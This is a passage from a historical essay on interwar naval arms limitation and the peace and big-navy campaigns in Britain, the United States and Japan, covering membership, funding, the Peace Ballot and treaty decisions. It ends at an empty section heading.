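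While Hamaguchi was in hospital, Foreign Minister Shidehara Kijuro stood in for him. In February 1931 he told the Diet that the emperor's ratification alone showed that the London Treaty did not endanger Japan's defences. The opposition accused him of making the emperor responsible for a political act, and members tried to attack him. The Evening Post's *London Naval Treaty* (1931) reports that only the sergeants-at-arms saved him from violence when the sitting resumed the next day.

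In September 1931 army officers stationed in Manchuria, in north-eastern China, seized the region without the cabinet's permission. The conquest was popular, and it weakened the argument that Japan was safest when it cooperated with Britain and the United States. A Seiyukai government under Inukai took office in December.

Early in 1932 a nationalist group called the League of Blood murdered Inoue Junnosuke, who had been Hamaguchi's finance minister, and Dan Takuma, the head of the Mitsui business group. On 15 May, young naval officers and army cadets shot Inukai dead in his official residence.

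Asada notes that three of the officers involved came from the Naval Academy classes that the Washington cuts had hit hardest, and does not think this was a coincidence. The cuts may well have embittered them, but that does not explain why the officers killed Inukai, who had led the attack on the London Treaty in the Diet. They wanted to destroy party government. The Seiyukai had helped to use supreme command against the cabinet, which strengthened people who opposed all parties.

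The officers' trials in 1933 made them popular. The magazine Tokyo Weekender reports that there were more than 110,000 clemency petitions and that many people openly praised the attackers as patriots. The naval court gave no death sentences, and its longest prison term, in November 1933, was fifteen years. A civilian court had sentenced Sagoya to death, although his victim had survived for nine months.

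Time's *Japan All Honorable Men* repeats the explanation a "high naval personage" gave a Japanese news agency, that sentencing even one naval defendant to death would have caused unrest among naval officers. Time added that no prominent Japanese would let the press quote him by name on the subject.

The killing also ended party cabinets. Saionji recommended Saito Makoto, a retired admiral who had supported the London Treaty, as the next prime minister. Hiranuma kept trying for the post. Hotta's *The Hiranuma Cabinet Movement* dates Hiranuma's bid for power with military support to the Privy Council's defeat in 1930. He allied with the Fleet Faction and the army's Imperial Way Faction, and he hoped to break the parties and the elder statesmen who supported them. Saito kept him out of office but had to accept many of the army's demands to do so.

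### How the navy built a mass movement

The navy had learned from 1930 that it needed organized support. After Manchuria, it saw the army spread its message through the reservists and decided to turn the navy league into a similar organization. Tsuchida traces the change to November 1931, when the league held its first national meeting of branch heads, which it had wanted for years but had been unable to afford. The vice-minister of the navy gave the visitors lunch and explained the navy's plans for the next disarmament talks.

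In March 1932 the league made Saito its president, breaking a custom that no naval man should hold the post. He became prime minister eight weeks later and kept the presidency. It is odd that an admiral who had supported the London Treaty led a society that soon campaigned against it. Tsuchida thinks Saito wanted to prevent a repeat of the disorder of 1930 by keeping naval campaigning in one organization. When a former petty officer asked for help in starting another society, Saito ordered the league to absorb it.

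From October 1932 the league asked prefectural governors, who were officials of the central government, to head its branches, with their education chiefs as deputies. By the end of the year it had done this in almost every prefecture. It also introduced a membership that cost one yen a year. For the previous twenty years the cheapest membership had cost three yen a year.

| Fiscal year | Members at end of year | Lectures and discussion meetings | Total audience |
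|---|---|---|---|
| 1933 | 32,059 | 352 | over 250,000 |
| 1934 | 75,816 | 1,054 | over 600,000 |
| 1935 | 161,006 | 684 | over 420,000 |
| 1936 | 180,716 | 573 | 416,000 |

The navy paid for much of this. In September 1933 it gave the league 25,000 yen to cover about two years. The league's original budget for that year was 27,500 yen. The navy gave it another 25,000 yen a year later. The league spent 41,678 yen on propaganda in 1934, about ten times its original propaganda budget for 1933.

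The Navy Ministry also controlled the content of the league's publicity. In May 1933 it told naval commands that it would make more active use of the league and the Yushukai, a society of retired naval officers, for publicity. The ministry would supply lecturers and material, and as many Yushukai members as possible would take leading posts in the league. It also wanted the retired officers to work with local reservist branches, which the army directed.

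The main theme was a coming "crisis of 1935–36". Admiral Osumi Mineo, navy minister since January, explained it to the governors in April 1933. In 1935 Japan's withdrawal from the League of Nations would take effect and the next naval conference would meet, and at the end of 1936 the Washington Treaty could expire. But the treaty would end then only if a government gave notice, and the Fleet Faction wanted Japan to do so, which meant that the navy's own policy would help cause the crisis it was warning the public about.

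The league's magazine also raised fears of an economic blockade and of losing the Pacific islands that Japan governed under a League of Nations mandate. In July 1933 it blamed past failures in naval negotiations mainly on "the indifference of the people".

The ministry also published a great deal under its own name. In the 1920s, journalists with naval contacts had argued the two factions' cases for them. *Return to great power competition* (2022), a chapter on the navy's public relations, finds that the navy lost control of the debate after London and Manchuria. From mid-1933 it tried to regain control by issuing large numbers of booklets and pamphlets. According to the chapter, the information in them was "remarkably complete" and a good guide to what naval officers really thought, so the navy was not simply inventing a threat for the public.

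### The removal of the Treaty Faction

Meanwhile, the Fleet Faction was taking over the navy. In 1932 Fushimi Hiroyasu, an imperial prince whose rank made him hard to contradict, became chief of the Naval General Staff. The next year Suetsugu took command of the Combined Fleet.

New rules in 1933 also moved power from the Navy Ministry to the Naval General Staff. *The Osumi Personnel Changes Reconsidered*, an article from Rikkyo University, notes that the ministry's administrators had traditionally dominated the navy and that the new rules made a conflict with them unavoidable. In 1930 Yamanashi and Hori had helped the cabinet get past the chief of staff's objections, but their successors would find that much harder under the new rules.

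Osumi then retired admirals of the Treaty Faction. He was an old ally of Kato, and as vice-minister in 1927 he had refused to let the delegates at Geneva accept a 65 per cent ratio. *The Decline of the Navy's Treaty Faction* (Watanabe, 2019) lists Taniguchi, Yamanashi, Sakonji and Terashima Ken among the admirals who lost their careers from 1933 onwards. Hori followed at the end of 1934. Watanabe attributes the removals to the Fleet Faction's intrigues and says that the faction's influence peaked in about 1933.

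### Leaving the treaties

In July 1934 Okada Keisuke, another retired admiral, succeeded Saito as prime minister. Okada had mediated between Kato and the cabinet in 1930 and helped save the London Treaty. But on 7 September his government adopted a policy that gave the navy almost everything it wanted. Japan would demand a common upper limit for all the naval powers instead of ratios, and would propose the deepest cuts in "offensive" ships. It would also end the Washington Treaty by the end of the year, jointly with the other powers if they agreed.

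The government told Ambassador Matsudaira and Yamamoto, its delegates to the preliminary talks in London, to say that these demands reflected the "ardent" wishes of the Japanese people. Tsuchida argues that this suited both the navy, which wanted to show that it would not give way, and the Foreign Ministry, which wanted other governments to believe that Japan still favoured cooperation and was only responding to public pressure. That same month the Foreign, Navy and Army Ministries set up a joint committee to guide public opinion. In October they agreed that the committee should keep opinion firm until the end of the main conference in 1935.

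On 15 October the navy league passed a resolution that closely matched the government's policy. It cabled the text to Yamamoto, sent translations to the American, British, French and Italian navy leagues, and held lectures around the country. When Yamamoto came home, he thanked the league for guiding opinion and supporting the delegation.

The other powers refused, and Japan gave notice alone on 29 December. Osumi defended the decision the following March in written answers to the Welsh journalist Gareth Jones. He argued that science and world politics had changed so much since 1922 that Japan could no longer rely on the treaty for its security (Jones, 1935).

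Jones asked why Japan needed a navy as large as America's or Britain's when Suetsugu had reportedly said that the country was easy to defend and impossible to blockade. Osumi replied that newspapers often misquoted people, and he declined to comment. He also said that the minimum needed for defence was "something absolute", although he was asking for a limit that would depend on what other countries had. The British Admiralty had run into the same difficulty with its seventy cruisers.

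### Did opinion change, or did it stop mattering?

One explanation for the reversal is that the Japanese public turned against the treaties. In 1930 public support helped Hamaguchi defeat the Privy Council, but by 1934 his successors were citing public demand as a reason to leave the treaties. Some of the change was certainly real. The conquest of Manchuria was popular, and the 110,000 clemency petitions were about ten times the navy league's membership when Osumi became minister. The historian Stephen Pelz, whom Tsuchida quotes, considered the navy's propaganda the decisive factor in ending the treaties. Tsuchida partly agrees. He thinks pressure from the Fleet Faction was already making the old policy hard to maintain, and rising public support for the navy forced the government into further concessions.

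The dates only partly fit this explanation. The league held 352 meetings in the year to March 1934, so its campaign was well under way before the government's decision of 7 September. But it still had only about 32,000 members in March, and most of its growth came after the decision. It passed its resolution against the Washington Treaty five weeks after the decision, so by then it was supporting an existing policy.

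Its membership is also a poor measure of opinion. When a governor leads a local branch and his education chief is the deputy, many people will find it sensible to pay one yen and join. Large lecture audiences are better evidence of interest, but people attend lectures for many reasons. The petitions were more spontaneous, but they show sympathy for the officers on trial, which people could feel without having any opinion on cruiser ratios.

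The campaigners themselves were not confident. In secret guidance to branch leaders in late 1935, the league warned that people were growing used to talk of a national emergency and losing their sense of urgency. In the accompanying lecture notes, it told branches to answer any unhelpful article in a local newspaper at once, and told speakers not to copy the notes' wording. Tsuchida interprets the instruction to speakers as an attempt to hide that the arguments had a single source. In the general election of February 1936, a month after Japan walked out of the second London conference, the Minseito, the party that had made the London Treaty, won the most seats. The result does not suggest that the public had turned against the party, though the vote was not a referendum on the navy.

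The other explanation is that violence and control of the navy made public opinion less important. Assassins had killed two prime ministers and a former finance minister. Any politician considering a compromise in 1934 knew what had happened to Hamaguchi, and knew that the naval court had since spared the lives of officers who killed a prime minister. Fear also makes opinion hard to measure. Few people were willing to defend the treaties in public, and the surviving evidence does not show who had changed their minds and who was keeping quiet.

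The strongest evidence for this second explanation is that both prime ministers between May 1932 and the decision to leave, Saito and Okada, had supported the London Treaty. Both were admirals with long political experience, and neither owed his office to the Fleet Faction. If the treaties had depended mainly on the prime minister's views, they should have been fairly safe. But in practice neither man could govern without a navy minister whom the navy accepted, and that minister was now Osumi. Hamaguchi had relied on Yamanashi, Hori and Okada himself to get the London Treaty past the naval staff. By September 1934, Yamanashi had been out of the navy for more than a year, and Hori had only three months left in it.

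The change inside the navy was therefore probably the main cause. A government that wanted to keep the treaties in 1934 would have had to overrule a united navy, which Hamaguchi never had to do. Public opinion still mattered, because a cabinet backed by the newspapers, the court and a new majority might at least have tried to overrule the navy. Manchuria and the navy's propaganda had made such support much harder to find.

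## How large, rich and popular was each side?

In Britain, the peace side was much larger than the organized big-navy side. The League of Nations Union recorded 378,059 subscriptions in 1929 and had 130 employees, according to its *Annual Report, 1929* (1930). *Creating Liberal-Internationalist World Citizens* (Wright, 2018) puts its peak paid-up membership at 406,868, in 1931. The Navy League had only 14,000 members in 1901 and lost members and branches in the quarrels of the early 1920s. The Air League apparently never had more than 8,000.

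The balance in the United States and Japan is harder to judge. Both countries' navy leagues had powerful allies among veterans' and reservists' organizations, but naval campaigning was not those organizations' purpose. American peace work was spread across many churches, women's groups and foundations. A dash in the table means the figure is missing.

| Side | Organization | Members | Money | Source |
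|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | League of Nations Union | 378,059 paid, 822,921 enrolled (1929); 406,868 paid (1931) | £43,040 headquarters income (1929) | League of Nations Union; Wright |
| Peace | National Council for Prevention of War | — | — | — |
| Peace | League of Nations Association of Japan | — | 100,000 yen from the Foreign Ministry (1924–25) | Fanning |
| Big-navy | Navy League (Britain) | — | £10,000 from Lady Houston (1936) | *Organised Militarism in Interwar Britain* |
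| Big-navy | Air League (Britain) | about 8,000 at most | — | *Organised Militarism in Interwar Britain* |
| Big-navy | Navy League of the United States | — | about $30,000 a year (1931) | Time |
| Big-navy | American Legion | — | — | — |
| Big-navy | Daughters of the American Revolution | — | — | — |
| Big-navy | Navy Association (Japan) | 9,652 (1930); 180,716 (1936) | 27,500 yen, original budget (1933) | Tsuchida |
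| Big-navy | Imperial Military Reservist Association | — | — | — |

### Who counted as a member?

The League of Nations Union (LNU) had two membership figures for 1929. The larger, 822,921, included everyone who had ever joined, except those headquarters knew had resigned or died. The smaller, less than half as large, was the number of subscriptions paid that year. The LNU admitted that its real strength lay somewhere between the two.

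Most of the difference came from people who joined cheaply and did not renew. Headquarters collected renewals from 64 per cent of members who paid a pound or more a year, but from only 38 per cent of those who paid a shilling. The LNU blamed the trouble of buying a postal order and posting a letter, and found that collectors who called at people's homes did much better. That is believable, but members who paid a shilling only when a collector came to the door were probably not very committed. Paid membership is the better figure to compare with other societies, and it was still many times that of the Air League.

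The LNU also had more than 3,000 affiliated organizations, of which 2,294 were churches and church societies. Others included trade union branches, miners' lodges and branches of the British Legion, the veterans' association. The LNU thought it would be wrong either to count all their members as its own or to ignore them completely. Memberships could also overlap, since a Methodist miner could have belonged to the LNU through his own shilling subscription, his chapel and his lodge.

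American coalitions also overlapped. Seven of the seventeen societies in the women's committee that protested against the spider web chart also belonged to Libby's council. Adding the two coalitions together would count those seven twice, and would also overcount individual women, many of whom belonged to more than one club.

Membership totals for the big-navy side would mislead for a different reason. Veterans could join the American Legion for company or for help with their benefits, women could join the DAR out of pride in an ancestor, and Japanese reservists could join a local branch with men they had served with, all without having an opinion about naval policy. These groups' leaders could speak in the name of a large membership without knowing what most of it thought about naval treaties.

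The British Navy League's charities reached far more people than its politics. *Organised Militarism in Interwar Britain* reports that the league's fund for the families of sailors killed in the First World War had raised more than half a million pounds by 1928. During the war, millions of schoolchildren reportedly gave a penny each in memory of Jack Cornwell, a sixteen-year-old sailor fatally wounded at Jutland. But people who gave to help sailors and their orphans did not necessarily want more ships, and in 1922 the league could not find £2,000 in guarantees to keep itself going.

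A small membership can also understate a group's influence. The historian Uri Bialer argues that this was true of the Air League, because it brought together almost everyone connected with civil and military aviation in Britain. His point is fair for a specialist lobby, whose few thousand members could include most of the people ministers would consult, but it does not show that the league had much support outside aviation.

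Some New Zealand branches of the Navy League published exact membership figures. The Canterbury branch had 907 adult members in 1926, according to *Navy League*, a newspaper report of its annual meeting. In an earlier report, also headed *Navy League*, the branch's chairman said that some businessmen had left because they thought the peace and the Washington conference had made the league unnecessary, a view he strongly rejected. After the treaty limits had ended, the Auckland Star (1938) reported that the Auckland branch had grown from 408 to 614 adult members in a year, which the branch attributed to growing public interest in naval defence. These are small numbers from one dominion, but they suggest that a successful treaty could lead members to leave a navy league even when its leaders accepted the treaty.

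### Money

The LNU's headquarters received £43,040 in 1929, about $209,000 at the exchange rate of the time. This was seven times what the Navy League of the United States raised in a year. The LNU also spent on a scale no navy league could match, posting more than 1.5 million copies of its journal and other literature that year.

It was still short of money. Headquarters received only about thirteen pence from each subscription, because local branches kept most of what they collected. A dinner at the Guildhall in London raised £6,896, including £1,500 from the auction of the manuscript of Journey's End, R. C. Sherriff's play about the trenches. Without the dinner, headquarters would have spent over £5,000 more than it received.

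The League of Nations Union (LNU) also relied on rich donors. In 1929 the chocolate maker Cadbury Brothers gave it £2,000 and Lloyds Bank gave £150. Both sides therefore received business money, but Cadbury did not stand to gain contracts from disarmament, as shipbuilders did from cruiser building. The LNU's largest donors mattered less to it than Lady Houston did to the Navy League. Her £10,000 gift in 1936 equalled almost a quarter of the LNU's headquarters income for 1929.

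The Air League was in worse trouble. In 1932 its chairman, Frederick Guest, warned that it would go bankrupt unless it acted immediately. By 1935 it had recovered so well that its leaders said it should spend as much as possible on British aviation rather than accumulate money. Its recovery coincided with rearmament.

In the United States, the Navy League's income was only part of the money on its side. The three shipbuilding companies paid William Shearer at least $46,750 over about three years, more than the league raised in a year. The navy also gave the league free research and, in 1931, agreed to distribute its speeches. The $30,000 that Time reported includes none of this help, so it understates the campaign's resources. The peace groups' income figures likewise leave out the halls, clergy and mailing lists that churches lent them.

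In Japan both sides depended on the government. The Foreign Ministry gave the League of Nations Association 100,000 yen in 1924–25, four times what the navy gave its own league in 1933. The payments were nine years apart, but the earlier one shows that the peace side was not always poorer. However, it relied mainly on the Foreign Ministry, which could stop paying and whose policy changed while the navy's grants continued.

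### Access to government

The LNU's officers in 1929 included leading figures from the British establishment. Its honorary presidents were Stanley Baldwin, Lord Balfour, the Labour minister J. R. Clynes and David Lloyd George. The Archbishop of Canterbury and the chairman of the British Legion were among its vice-presidents. William Graham, the President of the Board of Trade, spoke for the Labour government at the Guildhall dinner.

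Despite these names, Fanning judges that the LNU never became politically powerful, partly because of its ties to the establishment. He also blames its poor relations with Ramsay MacDonald and other Labour politicians, its refusal to work with other peace organizations, and its unclear position on what powers the League of Nations should have. MacDonald was prime minister during the London conference of 1930, so its poor relations with him were a handicap.

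The Navy League had fewer famous politicians than the peace groups but worked more closely with one department, the Admiralty. Philip Noel-Baker thought that the Admiralty and the public were bound to listen to a society that had every admiral of the fleet among its honorary vice-presidents. He was probably right, but the Admiralty already agreed with the league on most questions. The peace groups needed access to the government more, because they wanted it to overrule its naval advisers.

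Ministers paid attention to public support for disarmament even when they disliked it. *Britain's Policy-Making Elite, the Naval Disarmament Puzzle, and Public Opinion, 1927–1932* (1994) quotes Lord Salisbury, a senior Conservative minister, telling a defence committee meeting in April 1927 that the public hoped international talks would bring "some alleviation from the burden of expenditure" on the armed forces. He saw good reasons to reject one proposal in the disarmament talks, but thought that doing so might be "impolitic" given public opinion. His remarks are useful evidence because he had no reason to flatter the peace movement in a private meeting.

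The League of Nations Union (LNU) also had better access to schools. In 1929 the three associations of local education authorities agreed that every child should learn about the League of Nations, and by the end of the year the LNU had 773 junior and school branches. The Navy League had to persuade schools one lecture at a time, although many welcomed its speakers.

The Navy League also had some reason to feel that the Women's Institutes treated it unfairly. In 1929 the LNU reported a growing demand from women's groups, including the institutes, for its speakers and literature. Lady Denman, whose institutes stopped inviting Navy League lecturers in 1934, gave the LNU £142 that year. But the Navy League could have avoided the ban if its lecturers had spoken only about the navy.

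American peace groups had little access for their size. Before the Washington conference, Secretary of State Hughes arranged for President Harding to appoint an advisory committee to represent the public. It included politicians, defence officials and four women, but Harding left out pacifists and most members of the peace societies. Two peace groups later complained that the committee had rejected contrary views. In Fanning's opinion, the committee did what Hughes wanted by deflecting criticism from him and keeping the independent peace groups from interfering.

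American naval officers could advise conference delegations as part of their job, and their civilian allies benefited from this. Gardiner and Shearer used General Board records in 1924 to argue for more cruisers, and Shearer testified before congressional committees. Japanese officers had even better access, to both the cabinet and the emperor.

### Newspapers

Most of the press in the United States and Japan supported naval limits when governments signed the first treaty. The New York Times, the conservative American financial journals and influential Tokyo dailies all praised the Washington agreements. Most large Japanese newspapers still favoured limits in 1930.

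Most of the major British newspapers supported the LNU's Peace Ballot, but Lord Beaverbrook's Daily Express repeatedly ridiculed it and suggested that Lord Lloyd of the Navy League would make "an excellent dictator". The Daily Herald, one of the most popular papers of the period, called the Navy League "warmongers" and wrote that ministers should keep the naval experts under control.

Both sides could reach readers through newspapers that disagreed with them. The New York Times, which had praised the Washington treaties, published pieces by Shearer calling for more cruisers and submarines. The Baltimore Sun carried Captain Knox's attack on the treaties in 1922 and a DAR member's protest against her society's leaders in 1928. The Times of London printed letters from the Navy League, the Air League and the LNU. Owners probably mattered more when they took part themselves. William Randolph Hearst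 paid for Shearer's lawsuit, and Ogden Mills Reid of the New York Herald Tribune served on the American Navy League's executive committee.

### What did the public think?

There were no opinion polls for most of the treaty period. George Gallup began publishing national polls in the United States in October 1935, and regular polling started in Britain in 1937. By then Japan had given notice that it would leave the Washington Treaty. Later polls on rearmament could measure how people reacted to Germany and Japan in the late 1930s, but not what they had thought about the limits of 1922 or 1930. Fanning had to study pressure groups and political systems instead.

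The best direct evidence is the British Peace Ballot of 1934–35, a private national vote run by a committee that the LNU set up and Viscount Cecil (formerly Lord Robert Cecil) led. Volunteers took the forms to people's homes and asked everyone aged 18 or over to answer. The last column of the table leaves out people who gave no clear answer.

| Question, in brief | Yes | No | Yes, as share of yes and no |
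|---|---|---|---|
| Should Britain remain in the League of Nations? | 11,090,387 | 355,883 | 96.9% |
| All-round reduction of armaments by international agreement? | 10,470,489 | 862,775 | 92.4% |
| All-round abolition of national military and naval aircraft by international agreement? | 9,533,558 | 1,689,786 | 84.9% |
| International ban on making and selling arms for private profit? | 10,417,329 | 775,415 | 93.1% |
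| Economic and other non-military measures against an aggressor? | 10,027,608 | 635,074 | 94.0% |
| Military measures against an aggressor, if necessary? | 6,784,368 | 2,351,981 | 74.3% |

This was a remarkable response to an unofficial vote. Voters outnumbered the LNU's paid-up members in 1931 by about 28 to one. Arming All Sides' *A Vote for Peace* (2014) gives as one explanation the ballot's appeal to women, who had been able to vote on the same terms as men only since 1928. A member of the LNU deputation that took the results to Baldwin, by then prime minister again, told him about the ballot's appeal to women.

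But the ballot did not measure the opinion of the whole country. The National Archives' *Votes for Peace*, an account of that meeting, gives Cecil's total of eleven and a half million votes out of a possible thirty million. Turnout was therefore about 38 per cent, although it exceeded 60 per cent in some areas where activists were especially strong. People who disliked the LNU were probably more likely to ignore the form. The 10.5 million who supported an all-round reduction of armaments were only 35 per cent of those who could have voted. The rest are very unlikely to have all opposed it, but 92 per cent is certainly too high an estimate of support across the country.

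According to the record of the meeting, Cecil also claimed a majority of 13 to 1 for supporting the League of Nations. The totals give 31 to 1, so somebody may have reversed the digits.

The wording also helped the organizers. An all-round reduction by international agreement was easy to support because Britain would not have to give up anything until other countries did the same, and voters did not have to say how many ships Britain should have if the talks failed. The Navy League complained that the questions were misleading and agreed with a critic who called the ballot "an attempt to obtain subscriptions by a fraudulent prospectus". The complaint about the questions had some merit, though the charge of fraud was absurd.

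Voters were less united when a question named a particular weapon or raised the possibility of war. Nearly twice as many people voted against abolishing military aircraft as voted against a general reduction of armaments. The Air League was pleased that so many had voted to keep the aircraft. Cecil told Baldwin that the majority for abolition would have been much larger if the question had also covered the control of civil aviation. He may have been right about some voters, since both sides knew that an airliner could be turned into a bomber, but he could not know how many.

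The question on military measures divided people most. The Spectator (1935) noted "some uneasiness" about it as the results came out. Arming All Sides puts support for military measures at 58.7 per cent, rather than 74.3, because its total includes the 2.4 million people who returned a ballot but did not clearly answer yes or no to this question.

### People who wanted both

The ballot also shows that many people supported arms limits without rejecting armed force. Just over 11.5 million people voted. About 10.5 million wanted an all-round reduction of armaments, and about 6.8 million supported military measures against an aggressor if necessary. Given these totals, at least 5.7 million people, about half of those who voted, must have said yes to both, so the usual description of the ballot as a pacifist vote is wrong.

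Their answers do not show what size of navy they wanted, because the ballot had no question about it. But joint action against an aggressor would have needed warships, and the Royal Navy was the obvious force for Britain to contribute. A voter could easily want the great powers to agree on smaller fleets and also want Britain's to be as strong as any other, a combination the Washington Treaty had offered in battleships.

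LNU membership was also about average or higher in the counties with the main naval bases. At the end of 1929, the LNU had 204 enrolled members per 10,000 people in England as a whole, compared with 200 in Hampshire (which includes Portsmouth), 242 in Devon (Plymouth) and 249 in Kent (Chatham). These figures include members who had stopped paying, and most people in these counties had no connection with the navy.

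Some prominent people supported both sides at once:

- Baldwin was an honorary president of the LNU in 1929. Five years earlier he had written to the Navy League to support its Singapore campaign.
- Admiral Beatty, who insisted on seventy cruisers in 1927, was a vice-president of the LNU.
- Lord Wakefield was a vice-president of both the LNU and the Air League, and gave the Air League money.
- J. M. Kenworthy, a Labour MP and former naval officer, became a vice-president of the Air League in 1928 and sat on the LNU's executive committee.
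- A Major F. Yeats-Brown sat on the LNU's publicity committee around 1930. He was almost certainly the writer Francis Yeats-Brown, who resigned from the Air League's committee in 1931 because of its "pacifist tendencies".

Prominent people often lent their names to societies without doing much for them, so Beatty's place on the list does not prove that he agreed with the League of Nations Union (LNU) about cruisers. Committee work is stronger evidence of agreement. Kenworthy and Yeats-Brown apparently saw no contradiction between supporting the League of Nations and wanting a strong air force.

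In 1928 the Midland council of the Independent Labour Party, a socialist group affiliated to Labour, considered a resolution to expel members of "bellicose organisations" such as the Navy and Air Leagues from the Labour Party. According to *Organised Militarism in Interwar Britain*, some members opposed it. The proposal suggests that the leagues had some supporters in the Labour movement.

American senators held similarly mixed views. In February 1929 they voted 68 to 12 for fifteen cruisers, and in July 1930 they voted 58 to 9 for a treaty that limited cruisers. The only regular change of membership between the votes came in March 1929, when the senators elected the previous November took their seats, so many of the same men almost certainly voted for both. The American Legion's commander also endorsed parity with Britain while Hoover was trying to get it by agreement.

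Fanning finds that Japanese public opinion in the 1920s favoured a strong navy, although the government needed to save money. Interest in another disarmament conference grew in the middle of the decade, partly because people feared that Britain could threaten Japan from a fortified Singapore, the kind of danger usually cited as a reason to build ships.

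## Did the campaigns change what governments signed and built?

Campaigners on both sides said lobbying had changed policy. The British Navy League wrote in its annual report for 1936 that its work had been "a principal factor" in the country's turn to rearmament. According to *Organised Militarism in Interwar Britain*, Philip Noel-Baker used almost the same words to blame "air interests" for the failure of air disarmament. Neither account is reliable, because the league needed donors and Noel-Baker wanted someone to blame. A better way to judge the campaigns' influence is to compare the pressure on each decision with the best alternative explanation for it.

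| Decision | Organized pressure | Result | Strongest rival cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Treaty, 1922 | Strong for limits in the United States; little against them outside the navies | Signed | Cost of the fleets after the war |
| Geneva conference, 1927 | Peace groups for a treaty; Shearer and the British Navy League against concessions | No treaty | Disagreement between naval staffs over cruisers |
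| American cruiser act, 1929 | Strong on both sides | 16 ships, cut from 71 | Failure at Geneva; an ageing fleet |
| London Treaty in Britain, 1930 | LNU for; Navy League against | Signed, with 50 cruisers | MacDonald's wish for savings and American goodwill |
| London Treaty in the United States, 1930 | Peace groups for; Navy League and many officers against | Senate approved it, 58 to 9 | Hoover's wish for savings and British goodwill |
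| London Treaty in Japan, 1930 | Most large newspapers for; naval staff, opposition party and nationalists against | Ratified | Hamaguchi's new majority and support at court |
| Vinson–Trammell Act, 1934 | Peace groups against; naval lobby for | 102 ships authorized | Roosevelt, unemployment and Japan |
| Japan's notice to leave, 1934 | Navy and its league for; almost no open opposition | Notice given | The Fleet Faction's control of the navy |

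In seven of these eight cases, the president or cabinet got broadly what it had asked for, although the Japanese cabinet of 1934 was asking for what its navy demanded. The exception is Geneva, where Coolidge called the conference but then preferred no treaty to the compromise on offer. Campaigners may therefore have had little power, or they may have shaped what governments asked for in the first place. They most clearly affected terms, such as the number of American cruisers.

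### The Vinson–Trammell Act

The act of 1934 allows an unusually good comparison, because Congress had considered much the same proposal several times under a different president. In May 1930 Fred Britten introduced a bill to build the American navy up to the London limits by 1936, at a cost of more than $500 million. Andrade records that Congress took no action on it. A smaller bill, for about $91 million, failed in the next session. In January 1932 Carl Vinson, the new chairman of the House Naval Affairs Committee, asked for 120 ships at $616 million. His committee approved the bill but kept it off the floor because of the Depression. The Senate passed a similar bill 44 to 21 that May, but the House did not act on it.

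By February 1933 the navy was trying to avoid cuts. The Senate had voted to make every department spend 5 per cent less than its appropriation. The Secretary of the Navy warned that this would put three battleships and two aircraft carriers out of commission, and the House removed the clause.

Franklin Roosevelt took office a month later. He had been Assistant Secretary of the Navy during the First World War and had wanted a fleet equal to the largest in the world. On 16 June 1933 he gave the navy $238 million for ships from a new public works fund. The Navy Department had told the Senate in 1932 that nearly 85 per cent of the cost of a warship went to wages, but Hoover did not regard warships as acceptable public works. The navy quickly used Roosevelt's money to contract for two carriers, twenty destroyers, four submarines and several cruisers.

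Vinson tried again in January 1934. The House passed his bill by voice vote on 30 January, the Senate passed it in March by 65 votes to 18, and Roosevelt signed it on 27 March. It authorized the ships needed to reach treaty strength, mostly destroyers and submarines to replace old ones. Senator David Walsh of Massachusetts argued that without the bill the United States would be 102 ships short of treaty strength when the treaties expired at the end of 1936, while Britain would be 64 short and Japan would have no shortfall.

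The peace groups resisted less than they had in 1928. At the Senate hearing, only three witnesses objected to the size of the program, all from Libby's National Council for Prevention of War. Most of the discussion concerned how many ships private yards should build and how much they should earn. The Congressional Record (1934) lists a protest petition from residents of Great Barrington, Massachusetts, which Congressman Allen Treadway presented. In the Senate, Nye and Borah argued that a new naval race would benefit only the arms makers, and opponents kept the bill off the floor for nearly a month. The final act capped private yards' profits at 10 per cent and assigned alternate ships in most classes to government yards. Those terms addressed a long-standing complaint of the peace groups, though Andrade does not trace them to the groups' lobbying.

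The Harvard Crimson, Harvard's student newspaper, blamed the act on a "Big Navy clique" and on the prestige Roosevelt had gained from his recovery program. The second explanation is better, because the same congressman had failed with a similar bill two years earlier, when the navy's supporters were just as keen. Japan cannot fully explain the act either, because it had already seized Manchuria when the 1932 bills failed. The largest changes between the two attempts were a president who wanted the ships and an argument that building them would create jobs.

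Roosevelt still thought he had to reassure the public. In his *Statement Regarding the Signing of the Vinson Navy Bill* (1934), he cited "public misapprehension" and insisted that the law did not provide for the construction of a single additional warship. That was correct, because Congress had authorized the ships but not yet funded them. He also stressed that the bill approved a navy only up to treaty strength. Opponents had not stopped the bill, but they had apparently made him careful about how he described it.

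### Did governments decide first?

One school holds that governments limited their navies for strategic and financial reasons and would have done so without any campaign. Costlow (2022), a former Pentagon official, makes a version of this argument in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, saying that arms control usually ratifies decisions governments have already made at home.

His evidence for 1922 is good. In 1919 the British cabinet told the armed services to plan on the assumption that there would be no great war for ten years, and deep cuts followed. Kato Tomosaburo, the Japanese navy minister, had planned a fleet of eight battleships and eight armoured cruisers. When the American invitation arrived, he said there was no chance of building it and that he wanted to scrap the plan when he could. During the conference, senior officers in Tokyo told him that a ratio of 70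 per cent was "absolutely mandatory", but that a successful conference was "absolutely imperative", because Japan could not win a building race against the United States. Andrade similarly thinks that Congress, the American public and most presidents would probably never have let the US Navy finish its huge 1916 program, even without a treaty.

But Costlow also says that Congress hoped to placate "powerful domestic peace organizations". If so, campaigners helped to produce the political decision that the treaty then formalized. Costlow addresses whether treaties cause restraint, but he does not settle what part the public played in making governments want it.

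His last lesson is also hard to reconcile with his first. He argues that Congress was reluctant to pay for new ships in the 1920s and 1930s because it expected another treaty to limit or scrap them, and that British ministers had similar expectations. If so, the Washington Treaty shaped later building decisions as well as reflecting earlier ones, and a campaign that helped bring about a treaty could have affected shipbuilding for years, even if it changed no later votes.

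A more cynical version of the argument is that leaders used public campaigns as cover. The Foreign Office privately welcomed Churchill's attack on the government in 1930, and in 1934 Tokyo told its delegates to present their demands as the wishes of the Japanese people. According to Andrade, Secretary of State Stimson encouraged the Navy League in 1931 to rouse the public against a British suggestion for much smaller battleships, of 23,000 tons with 12-inch guns. Later that year Hoover appointed a committee to refute the league.

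In all three cases officials had already chosen their position and wanted public pressure to support it. These cases show that the campaigns were useful to governments, but not that they changed policy. Still, the tactic only made sense if foreign diplomats believed that public anger could limit what a government conceded.

*Britain's Policy-Making Elite, the Naval Disarmament Puzzle, and Public Opinion, 1927–1932* argues that British leaders had another motive for naval talks, which they treated as "a form of currency" to gain the goodwill they needed in disputes over debts, tariffs, oil and blockade. This motive fits MacDonald's approach to the Americans in 1929 and 1930. Public pressure may still have mattered, since the article also quotes ministers who worried in private about what voters expected.

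### How open was each government?

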